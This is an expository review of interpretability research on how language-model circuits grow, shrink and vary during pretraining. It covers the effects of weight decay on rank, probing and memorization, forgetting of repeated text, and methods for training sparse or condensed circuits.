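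The number of attention heads involved grew from 113 (11% of all heads) at the first checkpoint studied, after 20 billion tokens, to 423 (41%) at the end of training. Most of the early heads were active across many kinds of tokens. The number of heads active only for the answers to particular facts rose from 11 to 99.

This growth doesn't necessarily mean the circuit for any one fact became larger. The total includes every head that was active for at least some of the facts, and the model was still learning many of those facts. It first reached 80% accuracy on questions about places and sports at about 100 billion tokens, and on questions about people's names at about 290 billion. If different facts use different heads, learning more facts would raise the total even if each circuit stayed the same size or shrank.

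The heads for particular answers also changed a great deal. Only about 20% of those active in either the last intermediate checkpoint or the final model were active in both. But these two versions were nearly 2 trillion training tokens apart, so the heads may have changed gradually.

### Circuits that vary more between examples

Another way to judge a circuit is by whether the model uses the same components each time it does the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured this at ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Their six tasks included the John-and-Mary task, two-digit addition and multiple-choice science questions.

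For each example, they listed the 10% of heads and MLPs with the highest importance scores, or about 27 of the model's 272 components. They then identified the components listed for at least 95% of a task's examples. They measured reuse as the average share of each example's list made up of these common components.

Reuse was highest during the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task, or about 12–18 shared components. It then declined, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training stage, it was 19–26% on the John-and-Mary task and below 20% on the others.

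This decline may be compatible with the shrinking grammar circuit, although the two results seem to conflict. Reuse can't directly show whether a circuit is getting smaller, because the list always has 27 places. If only five components eventually matter for a task, the other 22 places go to components with low scores, whose order may change from one example to the next. Reuse would then fall even though the real circuit had become smaller and was the same for every example. It would also fall if the model had started using different components for different examples, and the measure can't distinguish these cases.

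The early values are also hard to interpret because the model performed near chance on several tasks for most of training. High reuse on a task the model can't do probably reflects components that process any prompt, not a circuit for solving the task.

The John-and-Mary task provides clearer evidence. Li and Subramani ablated the common components, using longer lists with 30% of all components, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from ablating a random set of the same size. The difference between the two drops was 50–70% of the model's original accuracy from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main training stage. It fell to 9–13% after annealing, a short final stage in which the learning rate falls and the model trains on about 51 billion tokens of selected text.

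The lower figure could mean that the task had spread to other parts of the model. There may also have been fewer common components to ablate, since reuse on this task fell to 7% in the shorter lists. Or the random components may have become more important, so ablating them for comparison would do more damage. Annealing affected tasks differently. On questions about the colors of objects in a passage, reuse rose to 30–33% and accuracy rose from 38% to as much as 98%. Because the data and the learning rate changed together, the experiment can't show which caused these effects.

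### How the method changes the answer

Li and Subramani also examined five finished models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters, and found that how much of a circuit is shared across a task's examples depends on the choice of units. They counted a component as common if it appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples. Common components made up a median of 89% of each example's circuit when the units were heads and MLPs, but only 4% when the units were neurons.

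The neuron circuits were much better separated by task, however. Ablating a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by about 29 percentage points more than ablating another task's neurons, while the difference for heads and MLPs was less than one point. Large components can therefore look like a stable circuit for one task because nearly every task needs them.

The low reuse of neurons is also less of a concern than it seems. The top 10% of neurons in these models is more than 20,000 per example, so 4% of them is around a thousand neurons. A small core of important neurons, like the one for agreement, could appear in every example while hardly affecting this measure.

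The method for scoring importance also affects which components are selected. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG, which Tigges and colleagues used, with RelP, which Yao and colleagues used. For the same task, only 23% of the heads and MLPs selected by either method were selected by both. When they used EAP-IG for two different tasks, the overlap was 56%. The two Pythia studies could therefore disagree about circuit size partly because they used different scores. Yao and colleagues' ranking changed little when they repeated it with a related method, at least in the final version of Pythia-1b, where 44 of the top 50 neurons were the same.

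Even the same method can find different circuits in the same model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task. Each model saw five random words, a sixth word, ten other words and then the first five again, and had to predict the sixth. The algorithm removed connections one at a time, keeping a removal only if it changed the output by less than a chosen threshold.

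Raising or lowering the threshold by one setting, a factor of about 2.5, changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three. Repeating the extraction with new words of similar frequency also changed the circuit. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two circuits extracted with different words shared only about 38% of their combined connections.

Word frequency in the training data had a smaller effect. In the four larger models, circuits found with rare words were somewhat larger than those found with common words. In the largest model, circuits found with rare words contained 3.2% of all connections, compared with 2.5% for those found with common words. There was no consistent difference on subject-verb agreement.

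These different circuits seem to do the same thing. Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range and added them to the connections shared by all ranges. The added connections helped with words of other frequencies 81–97% as much as with words from the original range. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most ranges were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

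A change in components between two checkpoints is therefore weak evidence of a new mechanism. Researchers first need to know how much two extractions from the same checkpoint differ. The fall from 555 to 21 neurons in Pythia-1b is much larger than the effect of slightly changing the threshold in Makou's experiments. The later changes, from 21 to 41 and then to 31, are small and could come from the measurement.

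The way researchers test a circuit can make it look more complete than it is. Some tests keep only the circuit's own connections, while others keep every outgoing connection from its components. Makou and colleagues found that keeping the extra connections could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Measurements also depend on the choice of examples. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, counted how many heads had to be ablated to remove 80% of a model's accuracy on factual questions. In Pythia-6.9B, it took four heads when the test included all the facts the model knew, but 93 when it included only the easier facts that smaller Pythia models also knew.

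In Qwen2.5 models, ablating one head was enough to disrupt recall with either set of facts. Venkatesh attributes this to the models' type of attention, in which several heads share some computations, but the two model families also differ in their training data and methods. In the larger Qwen models, the critical head was in the first layer, where ablation might damage the processing of almost any text, so the head could be necessary for recalling facts without being a clean circuit for it.

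### Why checkpoints can't isolate weight decay

Between two checkpoints, a model trains on more data and undergoes more weight decay, and its learning rate usually changes. Any of these could make a circuit shrink. The shrinkage was common across random seeds in the ten Pythia-410m runs, but weight decay did not vary among those runs. Yao and colleagues do not explain the shrinkage, but they speculate that the early circuit grows out of features that happen to be useful and then serves as a scaffold for a more specialized one.

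Weight decay alone seems to shrink unused weights too slowly to explain the change. With the illustrative settings used earlier (η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1), a weight that receives no gradient would keep about 62% of its size between steps 2,000 and 18,000. A neuron's effect depends on both its incoming and outgoing weights, so that effect could fall to about 38% of its original size. Over those steps, the number of neurons in Pythia-1b's circuit fell by 96%. These percentages aren't directly comparable, since even a modest change in the strength of many neurons could change k₅₀ a lot. But they suggest that the gradient was also strengthening some neurons, weakening others, or both.

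Weight decay could still contribute by favoring the more efficient neurons. Competition between tasks is another possible cause, since a neuron that helps only slightly with agreement might become more useful for something else as the model learns from more text. Testing these explanations requires models trained on the same data for the same number of steps, but with different weight decay.

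## Language models pretrained with different weight decay

Han and colleagues trained sets of language models that differ only in weight decay, a comparison that checkpoints of a single model can't provide. They did this mainly to test whether stronger decay makes a model better at learning new tasks later, which they call plasticity. They also examined the models' internals with linear probes and measured the rank of the attention matrices. But they did not extract circuits, so their results can't show whether a particular mechanism became smaller or easier to separate from the rest of the model.

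### The same models with more decay

The models used the open Llama-2 and OLMo-2 designs and had between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. All were trained in a single pass over their text. Most were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation. Because developers now often train models for much longer than this, one group was trained on 140 tokens per parameter.

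After pretraining, Han and colleagues fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on specific tasks. The table shows which λ gave the lowest validation loss (loss on text held out from training) and which gave the best average results after fine-tuning on six sets of reasoning problems.

| Models | Tokens per parameter | Range of λ | Best λ for validation loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
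| Llama-2, 0.5B | 20 | 0–10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1B | 20 | 0–10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4B | 20 | 0–1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 20 | 0–1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 140 | 0–1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Among the models trained longest, stronger weight decay raised validation loss from 2.609 at the default λ of 0.1 to 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. The model with λ = 1.0 typically gave the right token about 9% less probability than the default model. Yet after fine-tuning, both models with stronger decay did better than the default one.

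Han and colleagues trained their probes on each model's internal vector at the last token of a text. Besides the probe for positive and negative movie reviews, they trained one to sort news articles into four topics. Accuracy generally rose with λ, in every layer and in all five groups of models. Stronger decay can't have raised accuracy simply by making the models better at predicting text, because accuracy also rose at 140 tokens per parameter, where stronger decay made their predictions worse.

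Rank here is the share of a matrix's directions needed to account for 95% of its total strength. Stronger decay lowered it, as the theory of products of matrices predicts, but at the default of 0.1 the attention matrices were still close to full rank. The halving described earlier, in the matrices that determine where heads attend, required λ = 1.0. In the Llama-2 models, the rank of the matrices that determine what heads copy hardly changed up to λ = 1.0. Above that, it collapsed and performance dropped sharply.

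Stronger decay also reduced overfitting. In the OLMo-2 models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the gap between validation loss and the finished model's loss on its training text shrank steadily as λ rose. This gap is the study's closest measure of memorization, but it depends on the whole model's output, so a smaller gap could mean either that separate memorizing components had weakened or that the model had stored less about its training text in components it also uses for other things.

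Because only λ varied within each group, these changes can be attributed to weight decay. Han and colleagues are more cautious about whether the changes explain the better fine-tuning results, because they could not alter one change while holding the others fixed.

### How much decay a language model receives

The effect of weight decay λ depends on the learning rate η and the number of steps, so we can compare training runs by their total decay, the sum of ηλ over all steps. A weight that receives no gradient from the loss keeps about e^(−total decay) of its original value. In the modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues decoded, total decay was 0.001 × 1 × 40,000 = 40, so practically none of such a weight would remain.

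For Pythia-1b, the learning rate changes during training. EleutherAI, the research group that trained the Pythia models, published the settings for the version trained on deduplicated text. The learning rate rises from zero to 0.00025 over the first 1% of the 143,000 steps, then falls along a cosine curve to 0.000025. Adding it up gives:

- about 0.2 for the first 1,430 steps, at an average rate of 0.000125
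- about 19.5 for the other 141,570 steps, at an average rate of 0.0001375

With λ = 0.1, the total decay is therefore about 1.96, and an idle weight keeps 14% of its original value. The modular-addition network had received this much decay by about epoch 2,000, soon after it finished memorizing and long before its test accuracy rose.

The next table shows the same calculation for some of Han's models. The figures for 140 tokens per parameter are rougher because they are based on the assumption that the learning rate fell only during the last 10–20% of training.

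| Training run | λ | Total decay | Idle weight remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 1.0 | 40 | practically none |
| Pythia-1b | 0.1 | 2.0 | 14% |
| Llama-2 0.5B, 20 tokens per parameter | 0.1 | 0.13 | 88% |
| Llama-2 0.5B, 20 tokens per parameter | 1.0 | 1.3 | 27% |
| OLMo-2 1B, 20 tokens per parameter | 0.1 | 0.31 | 73% |
| OLMo-2 1B, 20 tokens per parameter | 1.0 | 3.1 | 4% |
| OLMo-2 1B, 140 tokens per parameter | 0.1 | about 3.5 | 3% |
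| OLMo-2 1B, 140 tokens per parameter | 1.0 | about 35 | practically none |

In the sweep by Nanda and colleagues, networks needed a total of roughly 5 to 10 to generalize. None of the OLMo-2 models trained on 20 tokens per parameter reached that range, even at λ = 1.0. At 140 tokens per parameter, the total was about 10 for the model with λ = 0.3 and about 35 for the model with λ = 1.0. These two models would be good ones to search for smaller circuits.

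In the 1B OLMo-2 models, the best λ for validation loss fell from 0.6 to 0.1 when training was seven times longer. This made the decay weaker at each step, but the total decay at the best setting rose from about 1.9 to about 3.5.

An idle weight is an extreme case, and the totals probably understate how quickly an unused mechanism can fade. A signal passing through two idle matrices in Pythia-1b keeps about 2% of its strength, and new gradients can overwrite old weights much faster than decay shrinks them.

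### More training is not the same as stronger decay

Training time and λ are interchangeable for idle weights, but the rank measurements suggest that they aren't for the weights a language model uses.

Han and colleagues also measured the released OLMo-2-1B model, which was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. If it used the same batch size and learning rate as their own models, which follow the OLMo-2 defaults, its total decay was around 40. That is as much as in the modular-addition network, and enough to erase any direction that receives no gradient. Yet its attention matrices were nearly full rank.

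The remaining directions therefore can't be left over from the random starting weights. Either they help the model predict text, or random variation in the gradients keeps adding to them. In the two-layer linear network described earlier, λ determines which directions survive once training has settled, and further training doesn't remove any more. Something similar may be true here, in which case training for longer at λ = 0.1 would never produce a rank as low as λ = 1.0 does.

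The learning-rate schedule may also matter. At λ = 0.1, the models trained on 140 tokens per parameter generally had lower rank than both the shorter runs and the much longer released model. Han and colleagues suspect this is because the learning rate stayed at its peak for most of training in these models but fell gradually in the others.

### Why the two sets of probes disagree

Stronger weight decay made the number of open brackets harder to read with a linear probe in Xu's bracket-counting network, but it made sentiment and topic easier to read in Han's language models.

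The amount of decay probably isn't the main reason for the difference. Decay clearly changed Xu's network a great deal, since the weight norms with decay were only 35–44% of the norm without it. Most of Han's models received fairly little decay in total, but the OLMo-2 model, with a total of about 35, followed the same trend as the others.

A more likely explanation is that the probes had different tasks. Xu's had to recover an exact number, while Han's only had to choose between two or four categories. Suppose a network represents a count n, from 0 to 6, as n². A linear classifier can perfectly separate counts above three from the rest, because it only needs a threshold between 9 and 16. But a straight line fitted to the same values has an R² of about 0.92, because the relationship is curved. Weight decay could therefore make a network's representation of a quantity less linear while also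 moving broad categories further apart.

The networks' training objectives also differed. Xu's network was trained to report the count, and its later layers could decode a curved representation from the first layer. Han's models were not trained to label sentiment or topic, which are broad properties that affect many predictions. Finally, Xu changed the weight decay after the network had learned to count, while each of Han's models kept the same λ throughout training. To separate these explanations, researchers could probe Han's models for an exact quantity, such as the number of open brackets in code.

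### Repeated data

A model gains little from memorizing a passage during a single pass over varied text, because similar text may never appear again. Memorization is more useful when the model trains on the same data many times, as in the grokking experiments, because it lowers the loss on every later pass.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models repeatedly on only 200 million tokens. With the default weight decay (λ = 0.1), validation loss eventually rose with too many passes or parameters, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes together for each model size. The last column shows the total decay, calculated from their settings.

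| Parameters | Passes over the data | Peak learning rate | Best λ | Total decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.003 | 0.8 | 15 |
| 300 million | 16 | 0.003 | 1.6 | 29 |
| 600 million | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 | 10 |

With these settings, larger models did better again, and the totals were in the same range as in the modular-addition experiments. The best 300-million-parameter model with λ = 0.1 had a total of 0.3, about a hundredth of the total for the tuned model of the same size.

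The best λ rose with model size and fell as the amount of data grew. This makes sense if decay mainly counteracts memorization, since a model with more parameters per token has more room to memorize. But Kim and colleagues measured only the models' performance, not whether the better models had cleaner circuits or simply fit their training data less closely.

They also found that when they averaged the predictions of many separately trained models, the best result usually came from halving the weight decay and doubling the number of passes over the data. Each model then overfitted more, but the models may have learned different things from the data, so their errors partly canceled out.

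*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compares λ = 0.1 and 1.0. In a single pass over the data, the stronger decay gave a higher loss at every compute budget. When training repeated the same 250 million tokens, the stronger decay gave a lower loss above about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, roughly enough to train a 100-million-parameter model on those tokens 21 times. The single-pass result seems to conflict with Han's 4-billion-parameter model, which did best at 1.0. However, Han's team tried only three values at that size, and their smaller models did best at 0.5 or 0.6. Differences in learning rate could also change how strongly the same λ shrinks the weights.

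The choice of which weights to decay also matters. Some models, such as OLMo-2, are trained without weight decay on the token embeddings. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports better results on repeated data from a recipe that uses the same matrix for the embedding and unembedding and applies weight decay to it. The recipe also rearranges the text on every pass, so the improvement can't be attributed to weight decay alone.

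### How models forget text

A model trained in a single pass can still memorize text that appears several times in its data. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested how long this memorization lasts. They inserted benchmark questions into the training data up to 144 times and compared the model's accuracy on these questions with its accuracy on similar ones it had never seen.

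In one experiment, the questions appeared in a 124-million-parameter model's training data between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The model then did much better on them than on the questions left out of its training data. After 12.5 billion more tokens of other text, the advantage had disappeared, even for questions that had appeared 144 times. In OLMo-7B, repeating each question four times raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points, and 25,000 further training steps removed 87% of that gain.

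To analyze the role of weight decay, Bordt and colleagues wrote the final weights as a sum of everything that training had added to them:

final weights = w₀ · θ₀ − Σ wₜ · ηₜ · uₜ

Here θ₀ denotes the starting weights, uₜ is the gradient step at time t, and wₜ is the product of (1 − ηλ) over all later steps. Weight decay therefore shrinks each past update at the same rate as a weight that receives no gradient. With Pythia-1b's published settings, an update from the midpoint of training keeps 62% of its size at the end of training.

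They then continued training the 124-million-parameter model with four strengths of weight decay. The model forgot the questions within about 120 steps at the strongest setting and over as many as 62,500 steps at λ = 0.1. In every case, it forgot them faster than the formula alone would predict. It also forgot them without weight decay, though more slowly, and it kept a small advantage on the questions it had seen most often.

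New data causes much of the forgetting, since the forgetting stopped before it was complete when the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens after seeing the questions. In modular addition, the same examples return at every step, so the gradient keeps reinforcing the memorized answers until another mechanism makes them redundant. In a single pass over language data, a memorized passage is reinforced only if it appears again, so it can fade even if nothing replaces it. Language models might therefore lose memorizing components with far less weight decay than toy networks need.

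Bordt and colleagues estimate that by the end of training, almost nothing remains of the updates from the first 40% of training for OLMo-7B, or the first 10% for the much larger Llama 3 405B. They conclude that these models have probably forgotten the text from those early periods. But a circuit that formed early can survive if it is useful for later text, because the gradient keeps rebuilding it as the original updates fade. For example, most of the neurons in Pythia-1b's agreement circuit at step 18,000 were still part of it at the end of training.

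### Text that stays memorized

Models can still reproduce some passages at the end of training. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied such passages in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, using Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They counted a passage as memorized if the finished model, given the passage's first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. They called a memorized passage "recited" if it appeared more than five times in the training data and "recollected" if it appeared five times or fewer.

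They wanted to know what strengthens these memories and what weakens them. At each checkpoint, they simulated a training step and split its effect on a passage's loss into contributions from the passage itself, from other text and from weight decay. Each contribution has three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity of the passage) × (size of the update) × (alignment)

Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that lowers the passage's loss fastest. It is positive if the update strengthens the memory and negative if the update weakens it.

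In Pythia-1b, both kinds of memorized passage aligned more strongly with their own updates than unmemorized passages did. The average alignment was 0.3–0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for unmemorized ones. Training on a memorized passage again therefore reinforced it more than training again on an unmemorized one.

Weight decay and training on other text tended to erase the recited passages until the end of training, especially from the model's lowest layers. This may be why these passages need so many repetitions. The recollected passages were much less affected. In the second half of training, weight decay barely tended to erase them, which suggests that the model stored them in a way that later updates mostly don't affect.

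Weight decay weakened memories less in larger models, and in the largest ones it slightly favored memorization on average. If this pattern continues, weight decay may do little to remove memorized text from the biggest language models.

Eichin and colleagues assumed a λ of 0.01 for Pythia, but EleutherAI's settings for Pythia-1b give 0.1. With 0.01, the total decay would be only about 0.2, and an idle weight would keep 82% of its value. The discrepancy should hardly affect the alignment results, because λ changes the size of the decay step but not its direction. It does affect any estimate of how much forgetting the decay caused.

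They also tested whether they could remove the memorized passages without damaging the rest of the model. Setting about 0.002% of Pythia-1b's parameters outside the embeddings to zero stopped the model from reproducing almost all 64 memorized passages, and the loss on ordinary passages rose by less than 0.1. This suggests some memorization is fairly easy to separate from the model's general abilities. But the researchers chose the parameters using the same 64 passages, so the result may not extend to other memorized text. The test for memorization is also strict, because a single wrong token among the 32 counts as forgetting the passage.

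In Pythia-1b, ablating one attention head in the first layer had a similar effect on most of the passages, but also raised the loss on ordinary text by about 0.25. The researchers found no equivalent head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, where the mechanism may be spread over several heads.

### Is there grokking in pretraining?

A language model as a whole can hardly grok in a single pass over its data, because each batch is mostly new text and the training loss therefore already measures performance on new text. According to EleutherAI, the Pythia models trained on the original data made just under one pass over it, and those trained on the deduplicated version made about one and a half.

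A model could still grok individual skills, first memorizing examples of a skill and later learning the rule behind them. This is compatible with Nanda and Lieberum's idea that a smooth loss curve might hide many small transitions. To demonstrate it, researchers would need to show that the model did well on repeated examples of a skill while still failing on new ones, and that the memorized answers lost their influence once the general mechanism had formed.

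The existing evidence doesn't show this sequence. In Kim's models, strong weight decay made the loss fall slowly at first and then quickly near the end, which looks a little like grokking. But training and validation loss fell together, and the learning rate was also dropping to zero. The shrinking agreement circuit in Pythia isn't a clear case either, because Yao and colleagues did not show that it began as memorization.

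In Pythia-1b, memorization and general ability seem to develop at about the same time. The model's loss on recited passages separated from its loss on ordinary passages by step 256, and its loss on recollected passages separated by step 1,000. By step 10,000, the model predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized passages correctly. Its score on a broad test of English grammar first plateaued at around the same point.

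Learning grammar doesn't make a memorized passage redundant, however, because grammar doesn't determine the exact words. So these passages are a poor place to look for cleanup. Eichin and colleagues also selected only passages that the finished model could still reproduce. If Pythia had memorized other text early on and later replaced those memories with a general rule, their sample would have excluded that text.

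## Training that targets sparse circuits directly

If weight decay produces small circuits at all, it does so as a side effect. Researchers have trained other networks specifically to have small circuits. If such a network does the same task about as well as an ordinarily trained one but uses far fewer connections, then ordinary training left connections that the task doesn't need.

### Shrinking weights and removing them

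Weight decay, like any L2 penalty, shrinks weights but rarely brings them to zero. An L0 limit caps the number of nonzero weights, whatever their size.

Suppose the loss would be lowest with four weights at 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and each contributes ½(w − target)² to the loss. An L2 penalty of ½λw² with λ = 0.5 shrinks them to about 0.67, 0.40, 0.13 and 0.07. None is zero, and their Gini coefficient stays at 0.41. A limit of two nonzero weights instead gives 1.0, 0.6, 0 and 0, so the two remaining weights keep their full values and the coefficient rises to 0.56.

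Unlike weight decay, an L0 limit also favors giving a feature its own neuron, since this takes fewer connections than spreading the feature over several neurons.

Gradient descent cannot directly minimize the number of nonzero weights because that count has no useful gradient. Reducing a weight from 0.2 to 0.1 leaves the count unchanged, even though the weight is closer to being removed.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

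Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoided this problem by enforcing the limit directly. They trained transformers on Python code, using AdamW with the common weight decay of λ = 0.1. After every training step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight still receives a gradient, so it can return if one step makes it larger than the smallest weight that was kept.

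The models started out dense, with nearly all their weights nonzero, and became sparser over the first half of training. In the sparsest ones, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero at the end. Gao and colleagues also tried a smooth approximation to the L0 count that gradient descent can use, but it gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing some code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The nodes of these circuits are much smaller than whole heads or MLPs, and include single neurons, single attention-head channels, and the points where a layer reads or writes one dimension of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

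To find a circuit, the researchers gave each node an on/off switch and trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. They held switched-off nodes at their average activity. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with similar pretraining loss. Ablating only the sparse circuit severely impaired performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

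The 16-fold difference may partly reflect how the researchers counted edges. Their method removes nodes but not individual edges, and in a dense model almost every weight between two remaining nodes is nonzero, so even negligible weights count as edges. If ten neurons each read from ten dimensions, a dense model has 100 edges between them, even if only 20 matter. Removing negligible edges from the dense circuits would make the comparison fairer.

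Small circuits aren't necessarily readable, so Gao and colleagues also worked through three of them by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects opening quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so most of their connections aren't used for this task.

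Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, much like Xu's bracket-counting network, and checks whether the average passes a threshold. This suggested that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, which suggests they use a similar method. The circuit is harder to separate from the rest of the model because its six main channels have 283 edges.

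### What sparsity costs

When Gao and colleagues made a model sparser without changing its total number of weights, its circuits became smaller but its pretraining loss rose. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed reduced both circuit size and loss. A wider model has more places to put the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them on average. However, they had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

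Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. Gao and colleagues therefore think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense models.

Even with a sparsity limit, training on more tokens generally made the circuits larger, although it lowered the pretraining loss. The researchers mention this only briefly and don't explain it. In Pythia, by contrast, the agreement circuit shrank without any sparsity objective. However, that result came from checkpoints of single runs, while this one compares models trained with different token budgets. The circuits may be larger in models trained on more tokens because they include additional cues those models have learned for the same task.

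Some nodes still had several meanings, especially in circuits for more complex tasks. The researchers suggest that a little superposition may help a model even when its weights are sparse, or that their models were still too narrow for every concept to have its own node.

Because large sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using small ones to explain existing dense models. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activity between the two models at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test on a different task had a weaker effect.

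### Do sparse and dense models share circuits?

A sparse model is more useful for understanding a dense one if both do a task in the same way. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that how similar the two models appear can depend on a detail of the software. They trained dense and sparse versions of a transformer to predict the next step in short logical proofs in the proof language Lean. For each version, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit. They then measured similarity by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one.

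The overlap between the dense model and one with 75% of its weights set to zero was 0.666, equivalent to sharing about eight of the ten heads. But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by the heads' order in the model, which favored the same heads in both. When Sheng and Fu used the same models and extracted circuits but broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a head on average.

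Overlap between groups of connections was also low, at 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline. High overlap can be equally uninformative. Extracting a circuit twice from the same sparse model gave an overlap between connection groups of 0.78–0.80, but a random baseline of the same size gave 0.75–0.77.

As with the changing heads in Pythia, low overlap doesn't show that two models use different methods. In one proof that Sheng and Fu examined in detail, the dense and sparse models passed information along a similar path through different components. The ranking of training conditions by circuit size also stayed the same when Sheng and Fu changed how they represented attention heads.

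They recommend that researchers report the kind of circuit they extracted, the threshold, the tie-breaking method and how much overlap to expect by chance. The first two also matter for Gao's result, because its 16-fold difference applies to circuit size measured by counting edges after removing nodes.

### Concentrating a circuit after training

Training a sparse model from scratch is expensive, but it's also possible to take an ordinary model and train it to do one task with a smaller circuit. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, tested this on eight language models with up to four billion parameters. The method looks for the smallest number of edges that satisfies two conditions:

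accuracy with only the circuit ≥ accuracy of the full model − 0.05

perplexity of the adapted model ≤ 1.05 × perplexity of the original

Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a 5% rise means the model assigns about 5% less probability to the right tokens. Here an edge connects a whole head or MLP to a later component. Closing an edge replaces its signal with the signal from a similar prompt that has a different answer, as in the test with John and Mary.

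Each round has four steps:

1. Estimate how important each open edge is to the task.
2. Close the least important 30%.
3. Train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, until the model's output through the remaining edges is close to the original model's.
4. Keep the change if both conditions hold on separate examples. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

Senthil Kumar found that the condensed circuits were smaller than circuits extracted from the unmodified models in 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, by an average factor of 8.1. The average factor was about 18 for the John-and-Mary task and for copying repeated tokens, 5 for subject-verb agreement, and 2.7 for completing the documentation of Python functions. In GPT-2, the John-and-Mary circuit kept 58 of 2,041 edges. The smallest circuits had three edges, but each edge can connect to an MLP with thousands of neurons,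 so these circuits are less simple than their edge count makes them sound.

The improvement came from changing the weights, not just from a more careful search. Running the same procedure without an adapter gave circuits 7.4 times larger on average. Training the adapter without closing any edges left the task spread over about as many edges as before. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task reduced the circuit's size by only about half.

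Cutting edges gradually mattered for the smallest circuits. Among circuits with 16 edges or fewer, median accuracy was 96.5% with the full procedure but 2.6% when Senthil Kumar closed all the other edges at once, even with much more training after the cut. This fits the evidence from modular addition, where limiting a matrix's rank from the start could prevent a network from learning the task, even though the finished circuit needed few directions.

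The models' general performance suffered. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by a median of 9% and by as much as 74%. The models could exceed the 5% limit because the procedure checked it on different texts. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 5–7 percentage points. The circuits for the other tasks typically stayed the same size, so condensation cleans up one behavior rather than the whole model.

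These results show that ordinary training leaves circuits larger than a single task requires. Nearly all the edges in the condensed circuits also mattered in the original model, so the procedure mostly removed the model's dependence on other edges. In GPT-2, the John-and-Mary circuit shrank from 61 heads to 24. Some of the heads it lost normally take over when the main ones are ablated. These heads are redundant for this task, but the models' worse performance on other text suggests that some of what they lost was useful elsewhere.

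### Are ordinary networks already clean?

Some researchers think ordinary networks are less tangled than they look. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged the common belief that circuits made of neurons must be large. Because of this belief, researchers often analyze the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe a model's activity using a few features from a large set.

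In Llama 3.1 8B, a standard dense model, keeping only about 200 MLP neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb in subject-verb agreement, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of it. This circuit was about as sparse as one made of autoencoder features.

Earlier studies found much larger circuits partly because they measured the MLP's output, which already mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Measuring each neuron's own activity made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and RelP, a better method for scoring importance, closed the remaining gap between neuron circuits and autoencoder circuits.

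However, a circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues also removed connections, they had to keep roughly 100,000 of them among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons to recover 80% of the model's performance. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

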